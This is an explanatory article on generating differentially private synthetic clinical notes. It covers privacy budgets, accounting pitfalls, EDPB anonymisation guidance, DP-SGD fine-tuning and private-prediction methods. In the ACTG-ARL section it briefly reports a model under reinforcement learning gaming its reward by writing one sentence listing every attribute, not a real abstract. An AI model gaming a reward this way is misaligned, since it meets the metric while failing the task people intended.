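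One objection to differential privacy is that organisations can pick whatever ε makes the data useful and call the result private. This is fair, but it applies at least as much to the thresholds used in overlap audits. Once the privacy unit is known, an ε of 3 has the same mathematical meaning for every dataset, while a BLEU threshold of 0.75 doesn't. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) also rejects the idea that the choice of ε is the method's real problem.

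The hospital can choose its privacy budget based on the harm it wants to prevent. For an HIV clinic's notes, where being in the dataset is enough to reveal a diagnosis, ε should be close to 1. For a general hospital whose main worry is copied passages, a higher ε with a very small δ is easier to justify.

### How the stated budget goes wrong

A hospital can choose a sensible budget and still publish a wrong number, because the accounting makes assumptions that ordinary training software breaks.

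Packing software joins several short documents to fill a training example. If an example contains two patients' notes, DP-SGD limits only their combined effect. Removing one note can then change that effect from the maximum in one direction to the maximum in the opposite direction, which is twice the change the accounting allows for. Some packing methods also split a note between two examples, so it counts twice. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard software.

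The way software forms batches can also make the calculated ε too low. Standard accounting assumes that every note enters each batch independently with a fixed probability, and it gives a lower ε because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained the note. Most software instead shuffles the notes and splits them into equal batches. The true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one, especially when training adds little noise, so a stated ε of 3 could be 12. Ponomareva and colleagues accept this mismatch in research that compares algorithms, but not in releases based on real people's data. The hospital should either sample notes independently, which they say only the library Opacus currently does, or add more noise.

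Some models also let training examples affect one another within a batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one of several subnetworks, a subnetwork may accept only a fixed number of tokens. One patient's note can then take capacity that another patient's note would have used, which changes the other note's gradient. Clipping each note's gradient therefore no longer limits that note's total effect on the update, which the privacy accounting relies on.

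The hospital will probably train several times to find good settings. If it runs 20 trials and a final run on the real notes, each at ε = 3, the final run's guarantee covers only that run. Simple addition gives a total ε of 63 for all 21 runs, although better accounting might give less. The trials count even if their models stay private, because their results determined the settings of the published model. The hospital can avoid this added privacy loss by tuning on public text.

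NeMo Platform's tutorial adds up the budgets of its example runs, but it counts a trial without differential privacy as zero. Such a run has no finite ε, so if the hospital published anything from it, the total would be unbounded.

Prompt writers can also bring private information into the generator. If a doctor who has read the notes writes the prompts, one prompt might ask for a note about a musician who fell at work and refused blood. The organ tuner's record would then affect the release in a way that the privacy accounting doesn't cover. Ponomareva and colleagues say that prompts for private evolution must contain no private data, but also that good prompts have so far depended on knowing the data well. The hospital could have someone who has never seen the notes write prompts from public templates and coding manuals. To match the share of pneumonia cases in the real notes, it has to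 estimate that share with added noise and count that estimate against the privacy budget.

Later releases also add to the total. If the hospital publishes synthetic notes every month at ε = 1 per patient, a patient treated in all 12 months has an ε of 12 for the year. If no patients came back, each patient's ε would stay at 1. Less obviously, ε also adds up for patients with notes in both years when the hospital includes last year's synthetic notes in a model's training data and then fine-tunes that model on this year's real notes. To detect overlaps, the hospital has to keep a list of the patients behind each release, and that list is itself sensitive.

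### What a privacy statement should disclose

Ponomareva and colleagues want organisations to publish, along with the data, the practical compromises they made and which uses of the private data the guarantee covers. The hospital's statement could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One patient, identified by hospital number; someone with two numbers counts as two patients |
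| Limit per person | At most two notes, chosen at random |
| Budget | ε = 3 and δ = 10^-8, for adding or removing one patient |
| Method and accounting | DP-SGD, independent sampling of notes, no packing |
| Tuning | 20 trial runs on public text, none on the private notes |
| Prompts | Written from public templates by staff with no access to the notes |
| Other releases | Sepsis count at ε = 0.5, for a total of ε = 3.5 |
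| Public model | Name and version; the guarantee does not cover its pretraining data |
| Known gaps | Facts that appear in several patients' notes have weaker protection |
| Tests | Methods and overall results, without scores for individual notes |

If a hospital describes its synthetic text only as "differentially private, ε = 3", readers can't tell whether the guarantee protects each patient or only each paragraph, or whether the hospital has published anything else from the same notes.

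### Official guidance

The NIST guidelines by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), Special Publication 800-226, are the most detailed official advice in the United States, and NIST lists no revision since March 2025. They arrange what an evaluator should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common pitfalls, termed "privacy hazards". NIST described the 2023 draft as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe parameter settings and allow certification. The draft also advised using existing libraries where possible and warned that a breach of the raw data would nullify any guarantee.

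European guidance addresses the legal question of whether a release is anonymous and therefore outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, adopted a new draft on 7 July 2026. Once final, it will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026.

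The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it passes three tests. It must contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person, and nobody must be able to link it to other data about the same person or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to analyse it further. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, and the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. For a public release, the hospital would have to consider neighbours, journalists and criminals as possible readers.

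Several parts of the EDPB's draft fit differential privacy with the patient as the unit. The EDPB defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to one individual, which would include all five of a patient's notes. To test whether an inference depends on someone's data, it suggests producing the output with and without that person's records and checking whether the inference works only when they are included. This is the comparison between D and D′. An inference that works equally well in both cases, like the insurer's conclusion about smokers, comes from the population, and the EDPB doesn't count it as a violation. The EDPB also treats membership inference as a possible breach, and gives the example of an "anonymous" dataset that reveals that someone belongs to a rowing club.

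But the comparison does not specify how similar the two outputs must be, so it does not determine a value of ε. Ponomareva and colleagues say that differentially private synthetic data can count as fully anonymous, given suitable parameters and tests. Under the EDPB's draft, the hospital would still have to show that its own release is anonymous. An ε near 1 would be strong evidence. At ε = 10, the bound allows a reader's confidence to rise from 1 percent to near certainty, so the hospital would have to rely mainly on tests.

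Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so average scores are poor evidence of anonymity. An attack can count as successful even if it identifies only one person, as long as the attacker has good reason to trust the result. An attack that is right about one employee's salary but gives no way to tell which employee it is right about does not count.

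Turning patient notes into anonymous data is itself processing of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it, plus a further exemption because the notes contain health data. The EDPB asks organisations to keep records of the process and the tests. It also advises them to reassess old releases periodically, since attacks improve and more data becomes available to link. The hospital can't recall synthetic notes that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to choose a stricter budget than today's attacks seem to require.

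## Fine-tuning a generator with differential privacy

Once the hospital has chosen a privacy unit and a budget, it can build its generator. The most established method is to fine-tune a public language model on the private notes with DP-SGD, the training procedure Google used for VaultGemma, and then sample synthetic notes from the fine-tuned model. The examples here again use 100,000 notes from 100,000 patients.

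### Labels as prefixes

The hospital puts a short label, such as "Specialty: orthopaedics | Admission: emergency", in front of each real note so that it can later ask for a particular kind. During fine-tuning the model learns what kind of note follows each label. Yue, Inan and colleagues did this with Yelp reviews in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022), using labels like "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0". Like prompts, the labels have to come from public sources.

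Ordinary training scores the model on how well it predicts every token, including those in the label. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) gives the label's tokens no weight, since the user always supplies the label. Kurakin and colleagues argue that the noise added for privacy otherwise corrupts what the model learns about the labels and makes it respond to them less reliably. Earlier researchers had added extra terms to the training objective to stop models from ignoring their labels, and Kurakin and colleagues suspect that this was the same problem.

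### One step of DP-SGD

Training consists of thousands of small updates to the model's weights. In each one, the software does the following:

1. It draws a random batch, including each note independently with the same small probability.
2. For each note in the batch, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error for that note.
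3. It clips the gradient. If the gradient's norm (its length, the square root of the sum of squares) exceeds a limit C, the software scales it down to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum.
6. It divides by the intended batch size B and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction.

As a formula, with θ for the weights, η for the size of the step and gᵢ for the gradient of note i,

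θ_new = θ − (η / B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C) + noise ]

Suppose C is 1. The organ tuner's note is unusual, so the model predicts it badly and its gradient might have length 5. Clipping divides every number in that gradient by 5. A routine note about a hip replacement, with a gradient of length 0.4, stays as it is. Adding or removing any one note can now change the sum by at most C, and the scale of the noise on each number is σ times C, where σ is the noise multiplier from the earlier example of a single noisy total. Clipping also removes most of the influence of the most unusual notes before the software adds any noise.

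### The privacy cost of thousands of steps

Every step uses the notes again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss at each step, because a given note has only a 1 percent chance of being in a batch of about 1,000. The noise is new at each step, so the small leaks partly cancel out, and the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

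Accounting software calculates the exact σ the hospital needs from its ε, its δ, the batch size and the number of steps. As the previous section explained, the result is valid only if the training software actually draws batches at random and doesn't pack two patients' notes into one example.

*Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of the noise multipliers needed for five datasets. All runs in the table used 2,000 steps and batches of 4,096.

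| Dataset | Records | σ at ε = 4 | σ at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of academic papers | 8,396 | 23.3 | 80.1 |
| Conversations between people | 17,940 | 11.4 | 39.4 |
| Medical abstracts | 75,316 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Instructions to chatbots | 180,000 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 1,939,290 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The smallest dataset needs far more noise because each of its records appears in almost half of the batches, while a Yelp review appears in about one batch in 470. With 100,000 notes and the same settings, the hospital would need a σ between 1.5 and 3 at ε = 4.

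### Comparing the noise with the signal

Suppose σ is 1, C is 1 and the batch size is 1,000. After the division by 1,000, each number in the average gradient carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. There is one such number for every trained weight, so the total length of the noise vector is about 0.001 times the square root of the number of weights, which is 1 for a million weights and about 32 for a billion. Without the noise, the average gradient can't be longer than 1, because no clipped gradient is. It is usually much shorter, since the gradients of different notes point in different directions.

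The obvious remedies are a larger batch and fewer trained weights. A batch of 10,000 would cut the noise by less than a factor of ten, because each note would appear in more batches and σ would have to rise. For the medical abstracts, Tan and colleagues needed a σ of 0.63 with batches of 256 and 3.01 with batches of 4,096, both at ε = 4. The larger batch cut the noise on the average gradient by a factor of 3.3, for 16 times the computation. At ε = 1 the factor was only 1.5. Once σ is well above 1, doubling the batch nearly doubles the σ required, and the hospital can reduce the noise further only with more notes, fewer steps or a looser privacy budget.

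### Training fewer weights

A developer can freeze a model's weights and train a small addition to it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a pair of narrow matrices to each layer and trains only those. Prompt tuning trains a short block of numbers that goes in front of every input. Kurakin and colleagues compared both with full fine-tuning on a model of eight billion weights. The table applies the calculation above (σ = 1, C = 1, a batch of 1,000) to the sizes they used.

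| What the developer trains | Trained weights | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 41,000 | 0.2 |
| LoRA | 20 million | 4.5 |
| The whole model | 8 billion | 89 |

LoRA did best, although prompt tuning would win easily if only the length of the noise mattered. Classifiers trained on LoRA's synthetic text were up to 11 percentage points more accurate than those trained on text from full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning only after Kurakin and colleagues changed how they initialised the trained block. The standard method, which starts from the embeddings of real words, gave very poor results under differential privacy, and small random numbers worked much better. Very small additions to the model probably also have too little capacity to learn a new kind of document.

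Tan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and got mixed results. On medical abstracts at ε = 4, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by three percentage points in next-word accuracy (how often a small model trained on the synthetic text correctly predicts the next word of real text). On instructions to chatbots, LoRA was better by about the same margin.

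Their results are also evidence against choosing a smaller model to limit the effect of noise. At ε = 1 on the medical abstracts, the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL scored 36.8 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for the smallest GPT-2, even though GPT-2 XL had a smaller batch and a noise vector about five times as long.

The length of the noise is a poor guide because it adds up the noise in every direction. In the hospital's example, the noise along any single direction, including the one in which the notes pull the model, is only about 0.001, however many weights there are. Most of the noise is in directions that have little to do with the notes, and a large pretrained model seems to tolerate much of it. Such a model also has less to learn, because it already writes fluently and knows much of the vocabulary. A capable public model with a LoRA adapter is a sensible first choice for the hospital,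 but the hospital should use public text to compare it with full fine-tuning.

### Sampling the release

After training, the hospital gives the model a label and has it generate a note, repeating this 50,000 times. Generating the notes uses no more of the privacy budget, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Kurakin and colleagues found that generating more text than the original dataset contained generally improved classifiers trained on the synthetic text, though the benefit tapered off.

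Matching the proportions of specialties in the real data uses some of the privacy budget. Yue and colleagues used the exact proportions and ignored the resulting privacy loss because it is small, but any privacy guarantee stated for a release has to include it.

The hospital also has to choose a sampling rule. At each step, Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together cover 90 percent of the probability. Kurakin and colleagues got better results by sampling from all tokens. Discarding the unlikely tokens probably removes some of the garbled words that noisy training produces, but it also removes the names of rare drugs and diseases.

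### Early results

In 2022, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 with differential privacy (ε = 4) on 1.9 million Yelp reviews and generated 100,000 synthetic reviews. Classifiers trained on text from the largest model were 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the real reviews.

Yue and colleagues also planted five canaries, invented reviews that contained private details such as a street address. When the training data held 100 copies of each, four of the five appeared in the output without differential privacy and none appeared with it. The hospital could not count on this much protection, because group privacy gives 100 copies an ε of 400, at which the formal guarantee is almost empty. The model trained with differential privacy still retained a trace of the repeated canaries. The researchers ranked each private detail among 10,000 similar candidates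 by the probability the model assigned to it. With one copy the average rank was 3,926, not far from the 5,000 expected by chance, and with 100 copies it was 969.

Another of their experiments shows how the noise affects uncommon subjects. They had a version of GPT-3 write differently worded reviews that mentioned beautiful Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, and added them to the training data.

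| Van Gogh reviews in the real data | In synthetic data without DP | In synthetic data at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3,678 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 57,040 | 32,271 |

With 100 reviews, the subject disappeared, and with 10,000 the model wrote about it more than three times as often as it should have. A disease that affects a few dozen of the hospital's patients could disappear from the release in the same way. The synthetic reviews were also shorter than the real ones, especially under differential privacy, though the difference was smaller with larger models.

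Ochs and Habernal (2024), in *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, question how private the early experiments were. Some Yelp users wrote several reviews, so a per-review guarantee protects them less. The reviews may also have been in GPT-2's pretraining data, which could inflate the results. Kurakin and colleagues had found that this data contained examples from benchmark datasets, so they trained their own model on public text after removing every passage of 50 or more tokens that it shared with their test datasets. Their classifiers still did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the real data with DP-SGD, and sometimes better, so contamination alone does not explain the early success.

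Ochs and Habernal also tried diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Ordinary language models did better, although the researchers had hoped that diffusion models would tolerate the noise in DP-SGD better, as they seem to for images. Most diffusion models for text have had no pretraining, which may explain some of the gap.

*Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's plan, and its results are less reassuring. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two Llama models on clinical notes. At ε = 1, 27 of 1,304 synthetic notes still contained protected health information, the identifying details covered by the US health privacy law HIPAA. Leakage was higher without differential privacy but did not consistently rise between ε = 1 and ε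 = 8. They conclude that private fine-tuning does not by itself meet the HIPAA standard for de-identified notes.

They are right about HIPAA, which concerns the identifiers in a text, but the result is weaker evidence that the guarantee failed. Any model that writes clinical notes will sometimes produce a name or date that also occurs in a real note, and such leakage would not depend much on ε. The hospital can avoid most of the problem by removing identifiers from the notes before training.

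### A small generator and private topic counts

A hospital may not have the hardware to fine-tune a model with billions of weights. Tan and colleagues designed a system called CTCL for this case, with a generator of only 140 million weights. It does as much of the learning as possible on public text, where there is no noise:

1. A public model describes 430 million web documents, giving such details as the document type and keywords. The generator then trains on these pairs until it can write a document from a description.
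2. A separate program sorts the pages of Wikipedia into 1,300 topics, each with ten keywords.
3. The data holder assigns each private record to its closest topic, counts the records per topic, and adds Gaussian noise to the counts.
4. It fine-tunes the generator with differential privacy, using the ten keywords as the prefix for each record.
5. It samples synthetic records in proportion to the noisy counts.

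The developers do the first two steps once, and anyone can reuse the result. The counts use little of the privacy budget. For the medical abstracts, setting aside budget for them raised the fine-tuning σ from 3.01 to 3.03 at ε = 4, and from 10.3 to 11.3 at ε = 1.

At ε = 1, CTCL reached a next-word accuracy of 34.5 percent on the medical abstracts, compared with 26.7 percent for ordinary private fine-tuning of the same small model and 36.8 percent for GPT-2 XL. Tan and colleagues call GPT-2 XL an upper bound, but they cut its batch size to 256 to save computation, so it might have done better with a larger batch. CTCL had no clear advantage in classifying Yelp reviews, where simpler methods already did well.

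They also tested which parts of the design matter by measuring perplexity, which is how unsure a model is about the next word (lower is better). Without privacy noise, adding the keywords lowered perplexity from 63 to 49, and the public training on descriptions lowered it only slightly further, to 48. At ε = 1, the keywords lowered it from 573 to 292, and the public training lowered it further to 126. Public training can therefore help much more when the private stage is noisy.

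Topics from Wikipedia may not suit a hospital. Suppose all its notes fall into 100 of the 1,300 topics. The other 1,200 have a true count of zero, but noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives about half of them a positive count. If the hospital sets the negative counts to zero, the empty topics will together receive about 4,800 synthetic notes, nearly 5 percent of the release. It could avoid most of these by dropping every topic with a noisy count below 40, at the risk of losing some rare conditions.

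Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *ACTG-ARL*, replace the topics with a table designed for the dataset, with columns such as medical specialty, age group and outcome for patient notes. A language model fills in a row for each real note, an existing method for private tables produces synthetic rows, and a privately fine-tuned model of one billion weights writes a note for each synthetic row. They tested this on 240,000 patient notes and on scientific abstracts. The synthetic text matched the real text more closely than text from CTCL or from plain private fine-tuning. Plain private fine-tuning also did much better than its reputation suggests when it started from a modern model instead of GPT-2.

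Filling in the table uses no privacy budget if the program handles each note separately, but the columns must come from public knowledge. Hu and colleagues used a commercial Google model to read the records, and a hospital that did the same would send every note to an outside company.

Privacy noise makes a model worse at producing text with the requested attributes. On the scientific abstracts, the output matched 66 percent of those attributes without differential privacy and 53 percent with it. Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each attribute it got right. This training used only synthetic rows and synthetic text, so it used no additional privacy budget. But the model learned to write a single sentence that mentioned every attribute and did not resemble an abstract. Also training the model on its own best full-length outputs solved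 this problem and brought accuracy close to the level without privacy noise.

### Repairing the language after private training

Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation*, address the clumsy language that noisy training produces. Their method, DPRefine, adds one stage before private training and one after it, neither of which accesses the private data. In the first stage, a small public model writes pairs of texts for the task, such as a passage and its summary. Automatic filters remove pairs with bad grammar, inconsistent numbers or too much repetition, and the main model trains on the rest. The second stage is DP-SGD on the private data. In the third, called self-distillation, the main model writes new pairs and trains on those that pass the same filters. The filters use only synthetic text, so the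 third stage is post-processing.

Ngong and colleagues checked 50 outputs by hand for each of three datasets at ε = 8. DPRefine's outputs had 84 percent fewer language errors than those of plain DP-SGD. For summaries of biomedical articles, the share of outputs with a spelling mistake fell from 92 to 10 percent, and the share with a grammatical error fell from 96 to 14 percent.

The comparison may overstate DPRefine's advantage. Ngong and colleagues report a batch size of 4 for the private training. If that was the whole batch, even a σ of 0.5 would put 125 times as much noise on each weight as in the hospital's example, so plain DP-SGD with a large batch would probably make far fewer errors than it did in their tests. They also tested summarising and paraphrasing, not the release of a dataset. The approach should still carry over, because a hospital can check its synthetic notes for grammar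 and impossible doses without using the private notes. However, only 30 percent of the model's news summaries passed the filters, and the share fell slightly at a stricter ε.

### What the method requires

The hospital needs access to the model's weights, which rules out commercial models that it can only query. With the weights, it can do everything on its own machines, so no outside company has to see a note.

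Private fine-tuning also needs many records. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it for datasets of more than 10,000 records and advise against it below 5,000. They expect the best quality with tens of thousands or more, even when the private text is very different from the model's pretraining data. Smaller datasets need more noise for the same privacy guarantee, and as noted above, σ was already 23 at ε = 4 with 8,396 records.

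Fine-tuning with differential privacy takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Clipping requires a separate gradient for every note, while most training software computes only the total for a batch. With 2,000 steps and batches of 4,096, the hospital would compute about 8.2 million gradients, or 82 passes over its 100,000 notes. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the software can process it in pieces and add the noise once at the end. Ghost clipping also saves memory by finding the length of each gradient without storing it. LoRA reduces the computation only partly, because each gradient calculation still runs through the whole model. A clinic with 3,000 notes, or one without suitable hardware, needs a method that leaves the weights unchanged.

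## Generating text token by token from private prompts

A hospital can leave a public model's weights unchanged and put its real notes into prompts instead. A single prompt could leak its note, so private prediction spreads the notes over many prompts and uses all of them to choose each token:

1. The hospital takes a batch of, say, 250 real notes and writes 250 prompts, each with one note and a request for a similar one.
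2. For each prompt, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.
3. A differentially private mechanism combines the 250 sets of scores and picks one token.
4. The software adds that token to the end of all 250 prompts and returns to step 2, until the synthetic note is complete.

The hospital needs a model that returns its token scores, but many commercial services return few or none. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) could not rerun an earlier method because OpenAI had cut the number of token scores it returned from 100 to 5. Running an open model on the hospital's own machines avoids this problem.

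### The exponential mechanism on four words

The exponential mechanism is a standard differential privacy tool for choosing one option from a list at random. Each option's probability is proportional to e^(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Language models already choose tokens this way, so Amin and colleagues add no noise and only limit how far one prompt can move the scores.

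The software clips each prompt's scores by shifting them all by the same amount so that the highest equals a limit c, then raising any score below −c to −c. It adds up the clipped scores from all the prompts and divides by the planned batch size s.

Suppose a batch has four notes, c is 2, τ is 1, and the synthetic note so far reads "Fell from". The vocabulary has four tokens. Three routine notes give identical scores, and the fourth is the organ tuner's.

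| Token | Routine note: score | Routine note: clipped | Tuner's note: score | Tuner's note: clipped | Probability without tuner | Probability with tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladder | 5 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| stairs | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 23.7% | 22.7% |
| bed | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 23.7% | 22.7% |
| organ | −3 | −2 | 12 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% |

The tuner's note makes "organ" 2.6 times as likely. No note could change a probability here by more than a factor of e^(2c/(sτ)), which is e^1 or about 2.7, so this token has an ε of 1. Without clipping, his note would raise the probability of "organ" from 0.13 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 8. If his prompt scored "organ" at 40 instead of 12, the probability would be 92 percent without clipping but would stay at 6.5 percent with it.

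Clipping also distorts the text. It raised the probability of "organ" from 0.13 to 2.5 percent even without the tuner's note. Amin and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, most of them wrong at any given point, so a small c makes nonsense more likely. A high temperature has the same effect, and at τ = 2.25 their text became incoherent until they restricted the choice to the public model's 1,024 most likely tokens.

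Earlier work protected the whole list of probabilities by adding noise to each one. Amin and colleagues calculate that, for the same privacy, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.2, on probabilities that run from 0 to 1. The chance of writing 30 tokens in a row with none corrupted would then be below 1 percent.

### The cost of each token

Every new token draws on the same private notes again, so the privacy loss grows with the length of the text, unlike with fine-tuning. Amin and colleagues track the loss with a quantity ρ, which adds up from token to token, and convert it to ε at the end. For a batch that writes r tokens,

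ρ = r · ½ · (c / (sτ))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ))

Settings of s = 250, c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 10^-6 produced good text. At these settings, a 200-token text has an ε of 1.5. Five such texts from the same batch have a total ε of 3.5, and 25 have 8.4.

Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private texts yield about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10. At that rate, the hospital's 100,000 notes would yield 2,500 synthetic notes, a twentieth of the number it wants, and they would be shorter than its real notes.

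But the yield depends on the batch size. By the formulas above, with c = 10 and τ = 2, 1,000 notes produce about 33 texts in batches of 64 and about 135 in batches of 250. Doubling the batch size quadruples the tokens each batch can produce and halves the number of batches, so the total doubles, but the model also has to run twice as many prompts per token. To generate 50,000 notes of 300 words, the hospital would need batches of about 1,700 notes at ε = 10 and nearly 16,000 at ε = 3, with one model run per note in the batch for each token.

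Ponomareva and colleagues advise against private prediction for fewer than 5,000 records. It can still suit someone who needs only a handful of examples, because generating a small output uses little of the privacy budget. Amin and colleagues tested this use with 1,024 news articles at ε = 1. They put 16 synthetic articles into another model's prompt as examples for sorting news by topic. That model was right 80 percent of the time when the examples came from private prediction and 68 percent when they came from a privately fine-tuned model.

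### Separate batches for separate texts

In the earlier work, the software drew a new random set of prompts for every token. This was slow because the model had to reread the text so far each time, and it produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy budgets. Amin and colleagues instead assigned each private note to one batch and generated each text from a single batch. The tuner's note then affects only the texts from his batch, so the privacy losses of different batches do not add up. If each of 400 batches uses ε = 3, the whole release has ε = 3. They generated between 2,500 and 200,000 examples per dataset this way.

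The rule that assigns a note to a batch must depend only on that note. Otherwise, removing one patient could move other patients' notes between batches. Amin and colleagues suggest computing the batch number from each note's text, which gives batches of uneven size. But in their experiments they shuffled the notes into batches of equal size, which their proof does not cover. If a patient has several notes, they should all go into the same prompt, so that the patient affects only one set of scores.

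### Paying only for tokens the public model would not predict

Much of a discharge note is predictable. After "shortness of", any model will predict "breath", and the hospital gains nothing by consulting private notes. Amin and colleagues therefore add a public prompt, which contains no private notes. At each step the software measures the distance between the public prompt's probabilities and the average of the private ones, adds noise to it, and compares the result with a noisy threshold. If the noisy distance is below the threshold, the software takes the token from the public prompt. Privacy loss increases only when the noisy distance exceeds the threshold, however many public tokens came before.

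The check works well for text with a rigid format. On film records with six fixed fields, at ε = 1 and τ = 2, it raised the share of correctly formatted records from 81 to 96 percent and the number of records from 94 to 893.

The method works less well for free text. Sun and colleagues tried to recreate PsyTAR, a collection of patients' comments on psychiatric drugs, and got no coherent text at any of the published settings. They then lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 0.5, so each private token used nine times as much ρ. The software took about 90 percent of the tokens from the private prompts, and the budget ran out before they had enough text to represent the dataset. Each private token also uses some of the budget for the check that precedes it, and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend leaving that check out.

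### Clipping around the public prediction

The public prompt can save more of the privacy budget if the software uses it at every token. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) subtracts the public scores from each private prompt's scores, clips only the differences to the range −c to c, averages them and adds the public scores back. Clipping does not affect general knowledge of English and medicine, because that knowledge is already in the public scores.

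In the four-word example, suppose the public prompt gives the same scores as a routine note, so the routine notes' differences are zero. The tuner's differences are −1 for three of the words and +15 for "organ", which clipping cuts to +2. His note raises the probability of "organ" from 0.02 to 0.04 percent, and the other three words keep their probabilities from the public model. The privacy loss is the same as before, but clipping no longer pushes up the unlikely word.

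On real discharge notes, the differences were spread about a tenth as widely as the raw scores, so a c of about 1 worked as well as a c of about 8. The privacy loss depends on c and s only through their ratio, so a hospital that lowers c this much can also cut the batch size and the computation by a factor of eight without increasing the privacy loss.

InvisibleInk also limits which tokens the software may choose. It takes the public prompt's top 100 tokens and adds any whose public score is within 2c/s of the cut-off, usually about ten more. This list doesn't depend on private data, so building it uses no privacy budget. Using the private prompts' top tokens instead would break the guarantee, because removing one note could make a possible token impossible, as deleting the matching sentence did with the cataract patient. The drawback of the public list is that a drug name the public model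 ranks very low can never appear, even if every note in the batch makes it likely.

### InvisibleInk's results on medical notes

Vinod and colleagues tested the method on the discharge instructions from 311,000 notes in MIMIC-IV-Note, 1.9 million Yelp reviews and 1,013 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to generate 1,000 synthetic medical texts of up to 500 tokens each. They compared these with real texts using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the distributions of two collections of text match.

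| Method | Private notes per batch | MAUVE at ε = 1 | MAUVE at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model with no private notes | 0 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Vinod and colleagues | 7 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Vinod and colleagues | 31 | 0.692 | 0.750 |
| Amin and colleagues | 63 | No text | 0.689 |
| Amin and colleagues | 127 | No text | 0.701 |

InvisibleInk matched or beat the older method with about an eighth of the computation. The older method produced no text in several settings because the checks against the public prompt used up its privacy budget. A version without the checks might have done better, although Vinod and colleagues had already given the older method an advantage by halving its privacy loss per token.

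The first row matters more to a hospital. At ε = 1, the private notes added almost nothing to what the public model wrote without them, and at ε = 10 they added 0.03 to 0.06. TinyLlama is a small model, and private notes would add more to a public model that knows less about medicine. But a hospital should always run this comparison, since text from a model that never saw the notes has an ε of zero.

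Savings in computation matter most for small collections. The court dataset would yield only eight synthetic cases with 127 cases per batch, but it yields more than 100 with seven. Vinod and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 synthetic Yelp reviews to sort real ones into 50 combinations of business type and star rating. Its accuracy was 33 percent with InvisibleInk and seven reviews per batch, and 29 percent with the older method and 127 reviews per batch.

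If each batch of seven notes produces one synthetic note, the hospital's 100,000 notes would yield about 14,000 synthetic notes, several times the rule-of-thumb yield but well short of 50,000.

### Why the text turns generic, and how clustering helps

A random batch of prompts might contain a birth, a cataract operation and a hip fracture. The model's predictions from these prompts differ on words specific to one case and match only on phrases that suit all of them. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 2024 method has this problem even with no privacy limit. On Yelp, the method's text had a MAUVE score of 0.13, compared with 0.87 for two samples of real reviews. A classifier trained on the synthetic reviews was still 89 percent accurate, so text can score well on a simple task even when it is unrepresentative.

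The remedy is to put similar records in the same batch. Existing private clustering methods worked badly because the noise grows with the length of the embeddings, and one method set to produce 500 clusters found nine. The 2025 paper finds cluster centres in public text based on Wikipedia and assigns each private record to the nearest centre. It then counts the records assigned to each centre, adding noise at an ε of about 0.1. It keeps the centres with the highest counts and reassigns the records to those.

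The table gives MAUVE scores at a total ε of 10. The second row is for a model without chat training, with two records in each prompt instead of one.

| Method | AG News | Yelp | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Different model and prompt | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| The same, with clustering | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Real text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

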